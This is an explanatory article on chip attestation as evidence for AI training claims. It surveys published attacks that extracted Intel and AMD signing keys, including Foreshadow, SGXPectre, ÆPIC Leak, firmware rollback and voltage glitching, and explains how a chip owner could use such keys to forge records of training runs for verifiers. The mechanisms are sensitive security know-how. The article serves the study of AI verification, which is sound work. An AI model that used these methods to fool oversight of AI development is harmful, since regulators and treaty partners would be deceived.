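# Stolen chip signing keys and forged evidence of AI training runs

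## How a chip signs evidence about a training run

Attestation is a procedure in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it, so that a distant party can check both. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want proof that their data sits in a protected part of a processor. Researchers have also proposed using it to check what a company or a state claims about how it trained an AI model. The party making the claim, which here owns the chips, is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier, which might be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of the idea, in which the prover's chips sign certificates confirming that a trained model came from specific code and data. A verifier who accepts the certificates learns how the model was trained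 without seeing the data or the weights.

Signed evidence depends on a private key that should never leave the chip. An owner who extracts the key can sign evidence of a fictitious run, meaning one that didn't take place as described. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors since 2018. Once a key has been extracted, the value of signed evidence depends on how the chip produces it and what else the verifier can check.

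### Keys, measurements and challenges

A signing key has two halves. The private half is used to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the public half can check that signature against the message. A successful check shows that someone used the private half to sign exactly that message, but not when, where or on what machine.

The manufacturer ties signatures to a particular chip by fixing a secret value in it, usually in fuses that nobody can reset. The chip derives its other keys from this root secret or certifies them with it. One of these is the attestation key, the private key that signs the chip's statements. In the usual design, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes briefly, the chip derives the attestation key from the root secret. The software under examination runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor meant to protect code and data even from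 the machine's operator.

The main content of the signed statement is a measurement: a cryptographic hash of the software that the machine loaded. A hash is a short number computed from a file's bytes. Changing one byte changes the number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's server processors build a measurement for a whole virtual machine. A small security processor on the chip takes the machine's initial memory page by page, and after each page it applies a standard hash function, SHA-384:

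new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each step takes in the result of the step before, so the final digest depends on every page and on the order of the pages.

The verifier compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement of software it already knows. If the source code is public, the verifier can build the program and compute the reference value itself. But developers of commercial AI models often keep their training code secret, and then the verifier has to get the reference value from the developer. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the verifier can then confirm that software with this hash is running, but not what the software does. The paper proposes running the code audit inside a TEE as well and signing the result. The developer then doesn't have to disclose the code, but the verifier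 has to trust another statement that depends on a chip's key.

The verifier also needs a way to check that the public key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer provides this with a certificate chain, a series of signed statements that each say which holder a public key belongs to. The manufacturer's top key signs a certificate for a lower key, that key signs one for the next, and so on down to the attestation key of a single chip. The verifier needs to know only the top key in advance.

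A chip could sign an accurate report in January, and its owner could present the same report in June after loading different software. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a report that contains it. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes such an exchange on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which brought TEEs to mass-market processors in 2015. The verifier sends the nonce to a program inside the TEE. The program prepares a list of claims and a public key, and puts a hash of the list into a report. A separate Intel component, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report comes from the same machine and signs it with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature, then checks the list against the hash in the report.

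### The five certificates of an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia introduced attestation of this kind with the Hopper generation of its data-centre GPUs. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the feature became generally available on the H100 in June 2024 and now extends to the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). Working on an H100, they instrumented Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. The GPU's firmware remains closed, so parts of their account are inference.

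Each GPU carries a device identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. The key is unique to that GPU and nobody can change it. Only one small processor on the GPU, the SEC2 engine, has access to it. When the GPU starts, unchangeable boot code runs first, and the GPU then loads and authenticates its first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of firmware and derives the attestation key pair from the mixture. Another GPU gets a different attestation key, and so does the same GPU after a change to the firmware that goes into the mixture. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the new public key, which completes a chain of five:

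| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Which key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nvidia's driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Nvidia's root key (self-signed) |
| Model | Nvidia's driver | Nvidia's root key |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's driver | The key in the model certificate |
| Device identity | The GPU | Nvidia's provisioner key |
| Attestation | The GPU | The device identity key in that GPU's fuses |

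The substitution in the top row matters because the driver runs on a machine that the verifier does not control. A compromised driver could deliver a false root certificate with a false chain beneath it. After substituting its own copy of the root certificate, the verifier checks the signatures up the chain and asks an online Nvidia service for the status of each certificate. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes this as real-time verification. Revocation takes effect at this step, since Nvidia can use the service to tell verifiers to stop accepting a certificate.

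The verifier then requests the report. Gu and colleagues found that it contains a block of data identifying the versions of the driver and the GPU's boot firmware, and 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads signed lists of permitted hashes for those versions from Nvidia and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. Nvidia's verification tools also check that the nonce in the report is the one the verifier sent and that a firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, according to the company's *GPU Claims*. For a sister product, the BlueField-3 network card, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* defines one such identifier as a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware.

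None of these hashes covers the training program or Nvidia's own driver on the host computer. One developer loaded a modified driver, found that GPU attestation still passed, and asked why in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. The reply was that the GPU signs measurements of its boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver directly.

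The computer's central processor (CPU) therefore has to attest to everything on its own side, including the driver and the training program. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how a verifier checks current machines, using an Intel report on the virtual machine together with an Nvidia report on the GPU. Intel runs a service that checks the Intel report and forwards the GPU report to Nvidia. The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the whole GPU report inside a field of the Intel report, so that one signature covers both. In all of these designs, the CPU's attestation key signs the statement about the training program, so it is at least as useful as the GPU's key to someone who wants to fake a training run.

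### From loaded software to a training run

A measurement taken at launch covers only what the machine has loaded by then. On AMD's processors, as Asad and colleagues explain, this typically includes the boot firmware, the operating system kernel and the starting state of the virtual machine. The measurement leaves out anything loaded or computed later, such as files from disk or code from the network. It therefore misses the finished weights and usually the training data. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) concludes that to connect a launch-time report with a particular model, an auditor would have to rerun the attested job and check whether it produces the same model.

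Designers get around this with a free field in the report. In AMD's report, the field holds 64 bytes that the program inside the TEE can fill as it runs, and the chip signs them along with the measurement. The field is too small for a training record but large enough for the hash of one. The program hashes the training data, trains the model, and hashes the weights. It writes these hashes into a document and puts the document's hash into the field. The verifier receives the document and the signed report, recomputes the document's hash, and checks that it matches the one in the field. The measurement in the same report identifies the program that filled the field. If that program records only data that it really trained on, the report links the data to the weights.

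Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built such a system on SGX. Their "proof of training" concerns a model M that results from

M = Train(D, A, T)

where D is the training data, A the model's architecture and T the training configuration. The signed statement binds hashes of M, A and D together. The program hashes each data file while reading it into memory, so that a dishonest host cannot swap the file between the check and the use. Other programs in the system sign statements about a model's accuracy, or about a single output, and the verifier joins them by matching hashes. If the accuracy statement and the training statement contain the same hash of M, they concern the same model. The test models were tiny by current standards, the largest having about 14.7 million parameters.

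A long run consists of many steps, often on several machines. Guo and colleagues have the hardware sign a record for each step, with a hash of the code, hashes of the inputs and hashes of the outputs. Records v and w connect when something that v produced is something that w used:

outputs(v) ∩ inputs(w) ≠ ∅

The system serves federated learning, in which several parties train one model together while each keeps its own data. An auditor assembles the records into a graph that leads back from the final model. Unapproved code appears in the graph as an unknown hash, and data altered in transit appears as a missing connection. If a participant skips a filtering step, the graph has the wrong shape. The graph includes the dataset as a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single top value changes if any of the data changes.

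It reduced training throughput by less than 12%. Asad and Grunseid measured a similar slowdown, 10 to 13%, when training on eight Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's protections switched on. The slowdown is therefore not a major obstacle at that scale. But Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between separate machines, and the runs that Baker and colleagues want to oversee use thousands of chips for months.

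### What the signature proves and what the verifier infers

If every check succeeds, this proves only that somebody who had the private attestation key signed this measurement, this nonce and this hash of a training record. The verifier wants to draw the much stronger conclusion that a genuine chip ran the stated program on the stated data and produced the stated weights.

That conclusion holds if the key exists only inside the chip, the chip's firmware measures software correctly and does not sign invented measurements, and the training program keeps an accurate record. The verifier can establish the last condition only by reading the code or relying on someone who has. Asad and colleagues warn that a valid signature only proves that a report came from genuine AMD hardware, and that the verifier still has to examine the contents. But the signature shows only that the signer had the key,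 so someone who stole the key could produce a valid signature without the hardware. Asad and colleagues also report that researchers extracted a root secret from one generation of these AMD processors, which was enough to forge reports.

Once the key is outside the chip, the remaining checks do little to prevent forgery. A nonce prevents the reuse of old reports, but someone who holds the key can sign a new nonce as soon as it arrives. The prover knows which measurement the verifier expects and can copy it into the forged report. The certificate chain also passes, because it belongs to a real chip made by Nvidia, Intel or AMD. Only revocation would stop the forgery at this stage, and it requires the manufacturer to know about the theft. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in AI training, an adversary with a leaked attestation key could produce bogus attestations to support false claims about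 a model.

The damage from a leak also depends on which secret is stolen. On AMD's processors, each attestation key is specific to one chip and one set of firmware versions, and is derived from a root secret by a one-way process. The key for one version therefore can't be used to compute the key for another, but a thief with the root secret can compute them all, including the keys for firmware that the manufacturer later issues as a repair.

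### When the owner of the chips is the suspect

Manufacturers designed these systems for the cloud, where a customer rents a machine and fears the company that runs it, or an intruder in that company's software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes TEEs as protection against software-level attackers, and the products built on them as collaborations between chip vendors and cloud operators. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that customers under this model distrust the cloud company as the operator of the software but trust it not to physically attack the chips in its building. *Kettle* (2026), which uses TEEs to certify software builds, similarly treats software access by administrators and technicians as untrusted and leaves invasive physical attacks by the hardware's operator out of scope.

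This is a reasonable trade-off for the cloud. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that providers would risk their reputations by attacking machines in their own data centres. The weakness it identifies is that an operator can produce a valid attestation from hardware it physically controls, and the attestation does not show who has that control.

When a prover makes a claim about its AI training, it is the party under suspicion, and it also controls the building where the chips run. In the cloud, a dishonest operator would attack the TEE to read the customer's secrets. A prover already knows its own code, data and weights. Almost the only thing in the machine that it lacks is the manufacturer's signing key, which it could use to deceive the verifier. It can spend months trying to extract that key, in private and with spare chips.

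Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker who watches the link between CPU and GPU, rewrites the boot firmware or pulls the GPU out of the machine. It excludes an attacker who opens the chip package, which Gu and colleagues note has a high chance of destroying the silicon. That risk is a weaker reason to exclude physical attacks when the attacker owns thousands of GPUs and can keep trying after destroying a few.

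Baker and colleagues want verification to hold up against states determined to cheat. They list physical control by untrusted actors among the inherent difficulties of relying on AI chips, and suggest physical monitoring such as tamper-evident cameras. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research into tamper-proofing essential because the people under scrutiny may have unsupervised access to the hardware.

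The systems that sign training records or code audits mostly keep the cloud's assumption that the chip is safe from physical attack. Duddu and colleagues let the prover control the whole computer except the TEE. Imamura assumes a malicious developer but excludes physical attacks from the protocol analysis. Guo and colleagues allow for participants who control the operating system and read memory through side channels, but they exclude physical extraction of keys from the security processor because of the cost and expertise it requires. That exclusion is reasonable for their example of hospitals training a shared model on patient data, but it is a poor fit for a state that wants to evade a treaty it has signed.

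### Three routes to a key

An owner can reach a key through side channels, fault injection, firmware flaws or a combination of these. A side channel is a by-product of computation, such as timing, power draw or the pattern of encrypted data travelling to memory, that lets an observer infer a secret. Fault injection means disturbing the chip at a chosen moment, for instance through its clock or supply voltage, so that it skips a check or does something else its designers never intended. A firmware flaw is a mistake in the code that guards the key, and exploiting one may require no laboratory equipment. Schneider, Masti and colleagues (2022) surveyed TEE designs in *SoK* and found none that defended against an attacker who manipulates clocks and voltages or takes the chip apart. They also reported that most commercial designs explicitly excluded side channels from their threat models. Manufacturers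 can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but flaws in hardware or in unchangeable boot code typically last for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues reckon that removing them could mean replacing millions of expensive processors.

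## 2018 to 2024: Processor flaws expose Intel's signing keys

Intel's SGX runs a protected program in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor closes to all other software, even the operating system. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) quotes Intel's statement in its developer guide that software outside an enclave cannot read or write enclave memory at any privilege level. Intel also encrypted enclave data in main memory to guard against probes on the memory bus. The attestation key depended on the same protection because the program that signs with it, called the quoting enclave, also runs in an enclave.

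Intel never promised protection against side channels, and researchers had already used them to extract secrets from enclaves. But those attacks exploited weaknesses in the enclave's own code, so a careful programmer could hope to avoid them. Confidence in SGX survived even after researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre in January 2018, two attacks that read protected memory on most Intel processors then in use. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) quotes some of the reactions. The International Business Times wrote in February that enclaves "remain protected and completely secure". In March Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX, correctly explained that the processor diverts outside reads of enclave memory to a page with no value, which did stop Meltdown.

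### A signature that hides the signer

The first SGX chips signed with Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme that Intel designed to protect its customers' privacy. If each chip had its own public key, a company that had checked one of its signatures could recognise the chip the next time. In EPID, each chip in a group has a different private key, but verifiers check all the signatures against one public key for the whole group. Intel explains that someone who checks a hundred valid signatures cannot tell whether they came from one device or a hundred.

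Dall, De Micheli and colleagues (2018), in *CacheQuote*, set out how this works. A chip's private key consists of a secret number f and Intel's signature on f. For each new signature, the chip chooses a random value B and computes

K = B^f

It publishes B and K with a zero-knowledge proof that the signer knows a number f satisfying the equation and signed by Intel. The proof convinces a reader of this without disclosing anything else. The message is an input to the proof, so the proof also serves as a signature on the message. The next signature uses a new B and therefore a new K, and nobody without f can tell that the two pairs came from the same chip.

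Anyone who knows f can identify all of that chip's signatures by checking whether K equals B^f. Intel can use this test to reject a key that it knows has leaked, but it cannot run the test if a thief keeps f private. Intel can also block the maker of a particular signature without knowing f, but only if it has a reason to suspect that signature.

*SGXPECTRE*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, reports that Intel put all chips with the same processor type and the same version of security-relevant firmware into one group, which contained millions of machines. A signature therefore revealed the processor's type and how recent its firmware was, but not which machine it came from.

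This would be a serious defect in evidence about AI training. A large run uses many machines, and each would sign its own statements. A prover with one stolen EPID key could sign for a thousand imaginary machines, and the verifier couldn't tell that all the signatures came from the same key. Intel offered a linkable variant, which keeps B fixed for each verifier so that K repeats whenever the same key signs. A verifier that insisted on this variant could have counted the keys in use, but it still couldn't have identified the chip a key was stolen from.

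### CacheQuote and SGXPectre

CacheQuote was a cache attack on the quoting enclave's signing code. A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor, and programs on the same core share it. By timing its own memory accesses, one program can tell which parts of the cache another has just used. In each EPID signature, the quoting enclave computes a value

s = r + H·f (mod p)

where H is a hash that the recipient can compute, p is a fixed prime and r is a fresh random number that hides f. Dall and colleagues found that the number of rounds in one of the enclave's loops depended on the length of r. Whenever they saw a shorter loop, they knew that r was unusually small, which turned the equation into an approximate one for f. Enough approximate equations determine f exactly. On a Dell laptop, the team needed fewer than 7,500 signatures.

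The attack did not allow forgery because, as Dall and colleagues note, it recovers only part of the private key. To sign as the chip, an attacker would also need Intel's signature on f. The quoting enclave also encrypts its signatures so that only Intel can read them, and the team had to modify the enclave to test the attack. In practice, only Intel could have carried out the attack, which would have let it recognise a chip that was supposed to be anonymous. The attack required control of the operating system but no physical access. Intel could close the leak with a software update because it came from the quoting enclave's own code.

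SGXPectre, also from 2018, recovered the entire attestation key. It exploited speculative execution, a technique that nearly all fast processors rely on. When the processor has to wait to find out which instructions come next, it guesses and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data those instructions brought into the cache stays there. If a secret determined which data was loaded, an attacker can recover the secret by timing memory accesses.

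The processor bases its guesses on what it has recently run, and on the chips that Chen and colleagues studied, enclaves shared this history with all other software. An attacker outside the enclave could therefore train the processor to guess wrongly inside it. The enclave would then briefly execute some of its own code at the wrong moment and leave traces of its secrets. The attack works only if the enclave's code contains suitable sequences of instructions. Chen and colleagues wrote a tool to search for these sequences and found them in Intel's development kit and two other widely used toolkits, so almost any enclave was vulnerable.

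Chen and colleagues then attacked the quoting enclave on a Lenovo laptop. An enclave can store data outside its protected memory by encrypting it with a sealing key, which the processor derives from a root secret. The quoting enclave stored the attestation key on disk this way. They read the sealing key from the enclave's memory while it was decrypting the file, then decrypted the file themselves. With the attestation key, they produced a valid signature for an enclave that had never run on SGX. In a separate test, the attack took an average of 6.6 seconds to read each byte from the processor's registers. At that rate, reading a 16-byte sealing key would take less than two minutes.

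SGXPectre required control of the operating system but not physical access. Intel repaired the flaw with new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor that implements its instructions. Chen and colleagues tested the repair in three ways and could no longer influence the processor's predictions of which enclave code would run next.

### Foreshadow

A programmer could in principle defend an enclave against SGXPectre by removing the dangerous instruction sequences, but not against Foreshadow, which two teams discovered independently and reported to Intel in January 2018. Van Bulck and colleagues point out that Foreshadow works on enclave code that has no flaws, and even on an enclave that isn't running.

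In Foreshadow, as in Meltdown, the processor detects a forbidden read, but before blocking it, passes the data to instructions that it will later discard. Meltdown failed against SGX because the processor returned a dummy value when a program outside the enclave tried to read its memory, so the discarded instructions never received anything secret. Van Bulck and colleagues discovered that the processor substitutes the dummy value only if it first succeeds in translating the program's address into a physical location in memory, using tables that the operating system controls. If the tables mark the page as absent, the translation fails, but the processor still forms a physical address and briefly looks it up in its innermost cache, the L1. Enclave data is unencrypted there, because SGX encrypts it only when it leaves the processor. The discarded instructions then receive the real data and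 leave a trace that the attacker can detect by timing.

The attack could read only data in the L1 cache, which holds a small fraction of memory, but an attacker could use SGX's own paging to put enclave data there. Protected memory was scarce, so Intel had the untrusted operating system move enclave pages out and back in. When a page came back, the processor left its decrypted contents in the L1 cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore bring in one page after another and copy out a whole enclave.

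Intel had implemented part of the attestation procedure in software that ran in ordinary enclaves, including the quoting enclave, with only the standard SGX protections. Its engineers had written that software carefully and erased keys from memory soon after use, but this did not stop an attacker who could read the memory at any moment. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted the quoting enclave's sealing key and used it to decrypt the machine's attestation key. They also extracted a key from Intel's launch enclave, which controls what other enclaves may start, and used it to start rogue enclaves on a production machine.

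To show that the attestation key was real, Van Bulck and colleagues built a program that imitated an enclave but ran outside SGX and signed whatever measurements they chose. Under EPID, verifiers sent signed statements to an Intel service that checked the signatures, and the service approved the forgeries. The researchers noted that an adversary with such a key could fabricate the results of any remote SGX computation. Those could include the results of an AI training run that never took place.

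*Foreshadow* reports that the extracted keys affect millions of devices. One leaked key could affect many machines because a statement signed with it looked the same as a statement from any other machine in its group. A verifier who knew of the leak could no longer rely on a signature from any machine in that group. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in SGX as a whole.

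The attack required no physical access, and its basic form didn't require control of the operating system, although having that control made it more reliable. According to Intel, it affected all Core processors with SGX, from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not low-power Atom processors. Van Bulck and colleagues thought a victim would be unlikely to detect it, since it leaves no trace in typical log files and an attacker with full privileges can edit the logs anyway.

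Intel responded to Foreshadow with microcode that empties the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave. The fixes for Meltdown and Spectre didn't stop Foreshadow, and an operating system update couldn't protect enclaves from an attacker who controlled the operating system. Besides installing the microcode, users had to disable hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core and its L1 cache at the same time. Intel planned to change the silicon in later processors.

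Intel first received a report of the flaw seven months before its publication in August 2018. During that time, anyone else who had found the flaw could have forged statements that Intel's service approved. The repair provided no way to tell any such forgeries from genuine statements, so a verifier of AI training would have to decide how to treat everything that vulnerable chips had signed before the repair.

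The Foreshadow researchers stressed that they had exploited a bug in the implementation and had not undermined the architecture of SGX, in a passage that Anjuna later quoted to reassure its customers. That is hard to reconcile with their 2019 article, which calls the design brittle because a failure to keep enclave memory secret directly causes attestation to fail. The second judgement matters more for a verifier. Intel could repair the bug, but as long as software inside an enclave handled the attestation key, the next bug that exposed enclave memory would also expose the key.

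### SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak

In 2020, SGAxe extracted attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave on machines that already had the repairs for Foreshadow. A risk analysis of SGX on defuse.ca explains that SGAxe relied on CacheOut, another speculative-execution flaw. Data that leaves the L1 cache passes through small buffers inside the processor, and CacheOut let an attacker read it there. Intel had earlier introduced a repair that overwrites these buffers, but an attacker could force new data into them afterward. As with Foreshadow, the attacker used the sealing key to get the attestation key, and could then forge statements. Neither attack required physical access, and Intel again repaired the flaw with microcode and issued new keys.

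According to the analysis on defuse.ca, CacheOut was a sign that processor bugs and their fixes were still poorly understood. The sequence of attacks supports this, because each time Intel closed the particular route one team had reported, the next team found another route to the same memory.

Some attacks on SGX in these years did not recover the attestation keys. Plundervolt used software to lower the processor's voltage until enclaves made calculation errors, and its inventors recovered other cryptographic keys from the faulty results. They did not break attestation, but according to defuse.ca, a well-engineered version of the attack could plausibly have done so, because attestation relies on similar cryptography.

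ÆPIC Leak followed in 2022 and did not involve speculative execution. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) described it as the first flaw in a processor's architecture to leak data without a side channel. The fault lay in the APIC, the part of the processor that manages interrupts. When software read certain undefined addresses in the APIC's range of registers, the processor returned old data that had recently passed between two levels of cache, including unencrypted data from enclaves. It should have returned nothing useful. Borrello and colleagues compare this to a program that reads memory before a value has been stored there.

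ÆPIC Leak returned secret data directly, whereas earlier attackers had to reconstruct it from noisy timing measurements. Borrello and colleagues used it to extract SGX attestation keys within a few seconds. In a test with 100 random encryption keys, a single run of the attack recovered the full key 94% of the time and took 1.35 seconds on average, according to the news site Security Affairs (*ÆPIC Leak is the first CPU flaw able to architecturally disclose sensitive data*). The flaw affected Intel's 10th, 11th and 12th generations of processors, which are newer than the chips that Foreshadow broke.

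ÆPIC Leak required administrator privileges but no physical access. It posed little threat to most computer users, because an attacker with those privileges can already read nearly everything on an ordinary machine. Cloud customers were also fairly safe from one another, since the software that runs virtual machines doesn't normally let them access the APIC's registers. The flaw mattered for SGX because SGX was supposed to keep secrets even from administrators. A prover administers its own machines, so these limits would not have hindered it. Borrello and colleagues saw only two short-term remedies, disabling this way of accessing the APIC or no longer relying on SGX. Intel then provided updates for affected processors.

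### The keys in the fuses

All of these attacks read keys from enclave memory, where the chip's root secrets are never stored. Chen and colleagues listed every key in the SGX design and found that SGXPectre could reach all but two. One is the root provisioning key, which Intel generates, burns into the chip's fuses and keeps in its own database. Intel uses it later to recognise the chip and issue it an attestation key. The other is the root sealing key, from which the chip derives the keys that encrypt stored data. Intel says it erases all its copies of this key once it is in the fuses. Intel can replace a leaked attestation key as long as both root keys remain secret.

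On 26 August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted the root provisioning key from an Intel processor and that the root sealing key was also compromised. He called the two keys the root of trust for SGX. The details were less serious than the announcement, which suggested a far worse failure than Foreshadow.

Lauverjat's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* gives the fullest account. Lauverjat's employer, Mithril Security, sold a product based on SGX and had an interest in the technology's reputation, but the technical points are specific. Intel's microcode failed to clear the two keys after use on four families of low-power processors: Denverton, Apollo Lake, Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh. Only the last two support SGX, and Intel had discontinued all four.

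The keys that Ermolov read were also still encrypted. The chip stores them in its fuses, encrypted with another key, the global wrapping key, which Intel builds into the processor's circuitry. Ermolov did not have that key in August 2024, and Lauverjat reports that Ermolov and Intel agreed on this. Without it, the extracted values were useless to a forger. Lauverjat therefore called the finding a weakness nobody could exploit, and heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* likewise judged that it had little practical significance.

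Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to their test systems and that these systems lacked the latest fixes. The researchers got in through flaws dating back as far as 2017. The machines' manufacturers had also failed to turn on write protection for the flash memory, a step Intel recommends at the end of production. These points gave most customers good reason not to worry, but they are less reassuring when the attacker owns the chip, because an owner can decline updates or look for a machine that left the factory with the protection off.

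Updates can't undo this kind of leak either, because they can stop further extraction from a chip but can't change its fuses. Lauverjat acknowledged that the loss of security on an affected chip is permanent and that everything then depends on keeping the global wrapping key secret. Each chip has its own fused keys, but all chips made from the same lithographic mask share one wrapping key. An attacker with both a chip's fused keys and the wrapping key could forge attestations. Reading the wrapping key from the circuitry would require very expensive equipment, so Lauverjat considered a software flaw the more realistic danger.

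A Positive Technologies researcher later claimed to have extracted the global wrapping key from a Gemini Lake machine. Intel responded in a notice on its community site. It changed the information its attestation system gives about the first potentially affected processor model to refer to an updated security advisory. If the claim is correct, Lauverjat's reassurance no longer holds for that model, because an attacker with a vulnerable Gemini Lake chip could decrypt its root secrets and derive its other keys from them.

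In March 2025 Positive Technologies announced that it had extracted another secret, the fuse encryption key, which protects security fuses in Intel chips and is distinct from the global wrapping key. Intel's *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) replied that the company's analysis of the researchers' reports had not changed and that Intel had learned of the underlying vulnerabilities between 2017 and 2021.

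The direct danger to evidence about AI training is small. Gemini Lake processors went into inexpensive computers, and a verifier that expects statements from data-centre servers can refuse any from these processors. But the case shows that an attacker with enough time and physical access to a chip can reach secrets that software attacks on enclave memory did not reach. According to heise online, Ermolov had worked on the problem for several years.

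### From group keys to per-chip certificates

Intel responded to the software attacks by tying attestation keys to the microcode version. A repaired chip received a new key in a new group, so Intel's attestation service could recognise signatures from unrepaired chips. Chen and colleagues judged this an effective defence against both SGXPectre and Foreshadow, but it depended on the verifier. When a valid signature came from an outdated machine, the service returned a warning and let the verifier decide whether to accept it. Chen and colleagues advised treating such a machine as untrustworthy, since the signature might come from a stolen key. A verifier who ignored the warning to avoid rejecting honest customers with old firmware would have accepted forgeries too.

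Intel also moved away from group signatures. In 2018 it introduced a second scheme, in which each chip has its own certificate from Intel and produces ordinary signatures. It did so largely for commercial reasons, because data centre operators wanted to check statements themselves without sending each one to Intel and had little use for anonymity among their own servers. Later server processors supported only the new scheme, and Intel closed its EPID attestation service in April 2025.

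The change makes forgery easier to trace, because a verifier can now see which chip's certificate backs each statement and notice when one chip appears to be in two places. If Intel learns that a chip's key has leaked, it can withdraw that chip's certificate without casting doubt on millions of others. Intel publishes lists of withdrawn certificates for verifiers to check. A prover can no longer use one stolen key to impersonate a thousand machines. To invent a large training run, it would have to extract a key from every chip it claims to have used.

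## 2019 to 2025: Firmware flaws and voltage glitching defeat AMD's secure processor

Foreshadow and its successors worked because Intel's signing software ran on the same cores as the attacker's programs. AMD kept its keys on a separate, small ARM core built into each of its modern processors. AMD introduced this core in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor and now calls it the Secure Processor. It is on the same silicon as the main cores, but it has its own memory, starts before the main cores, and runs firmware that AMD supplies and signs.

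In 2016 AMD announced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which relies on this core. SEV encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine, whereas SGX protects part of a program. The Secure Processor generates the encryption key and keeps it from the hypervisor, the software that a cloud company uses to run its customers' virtual machines. The processor also handles attestation, which includes measuring the virtual machine's starting memory.

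Software on the main cores can't read the Secure Processor's memory, which was good reason to expect AMD's keys to survive attacks on shared caches and buffers. The drawback is that the security of those keys depends on one small core, and anyone who can run their own code on it gets both the memory encryption keys and the signing keys.

### Reinstalling old firmware

In the first version of SEV, the attestation key was the chip endorsement key. The Secure Processor derives this key from a secret in the chip's fuses and uses it to certify its keys for communicating with customers. AMD signs a certificate for each chip's key and puts the certificate on a public server, where customers can look it up by the chip's identity number.

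In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) examined how the Secure Processor loads its firmware on Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. Boot code that nobody can change loads a small operating system from a flash chip on the motherboard and checks AMD's signature on it. The operating system then loads the SEV firmware and checks its signature too. A flaw in the second check let the researchers substitute their own SEV firmware, which could read all of the Secure Processor's memory. They extracted the endorsement keys of three processors and, as proof, signed their paper's title with them. Anyone can check the signatures against AMD's own certificates.

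The attack required the ability to rewrite the flash chip. On some motherboards an administrator can do this remotely.

AMD had already repaired the flaw, but the boot code accepted any operating system that AMD had ever signed for these chips. An owner could therefore reinstall the flawed version on a patched machine and extract the key. The key didn't depend on the firmware, so it remained valid for the life of the processor. Customers couldn't reliably insist on repaired firmware, because the firmware reported its own version and altered firmware could report any number.

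AMD told the researchers that it could lock out the old firmware by changing which signing key the boot code trusts. Buhren and colleagues looked at ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done so. The change would not have invalidated a key that someone had already extracted.

With one stolen key, a cloud company could pass off a machine without SEV as a protected one. The researchers suggest the motive could be commercial as well as criminal. Hypervisors save memory by keeping a single copy of pages that are identical across customers. Encryption prevents this, so a company that faked SEV could charge for protection and still save the memory.

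### One wrong comparison

The 2019 attack applied only to Naples and depended on a programming error that AMD could avoid in later chips. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that works even if the firmware has no errors.

A processor computes correctly only while its supply voltage stays within a certain range. If the voltage drops for a moment, an instruction may give a wrong result or not take effect. Most of these faults crash the machine. But a signature check ends in a comparison that determines whether the processor continues or stops, and a fault at that moment can make it continue when it should stop.

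The researchers targeted the first comparison in the Secure Processor's startup. The boot code loads a public key from the flash chip, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash of AMD's key, which is built into the processor. The researchers put their own public key in the flash chip. Normally the comparison would then fail and the machine wouldn't start. When a voltage drop made the processor accept the key, the later signature checks ran normally but used the researchers' key, so they accepted the researchers' firmware.

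The attack succeeded on one processor from each of the three generations that supported SEV at the time. The table shows the results after the team tuned the attack to each processor.

| Generation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples (Zen 1) | 18,309 | 36 | 0.197% |
| Rome (Zen 2) | 3,467 | 6 | 0.173% |
| Milan (Zen 3) | 4,653 | 6 | 0.129% |

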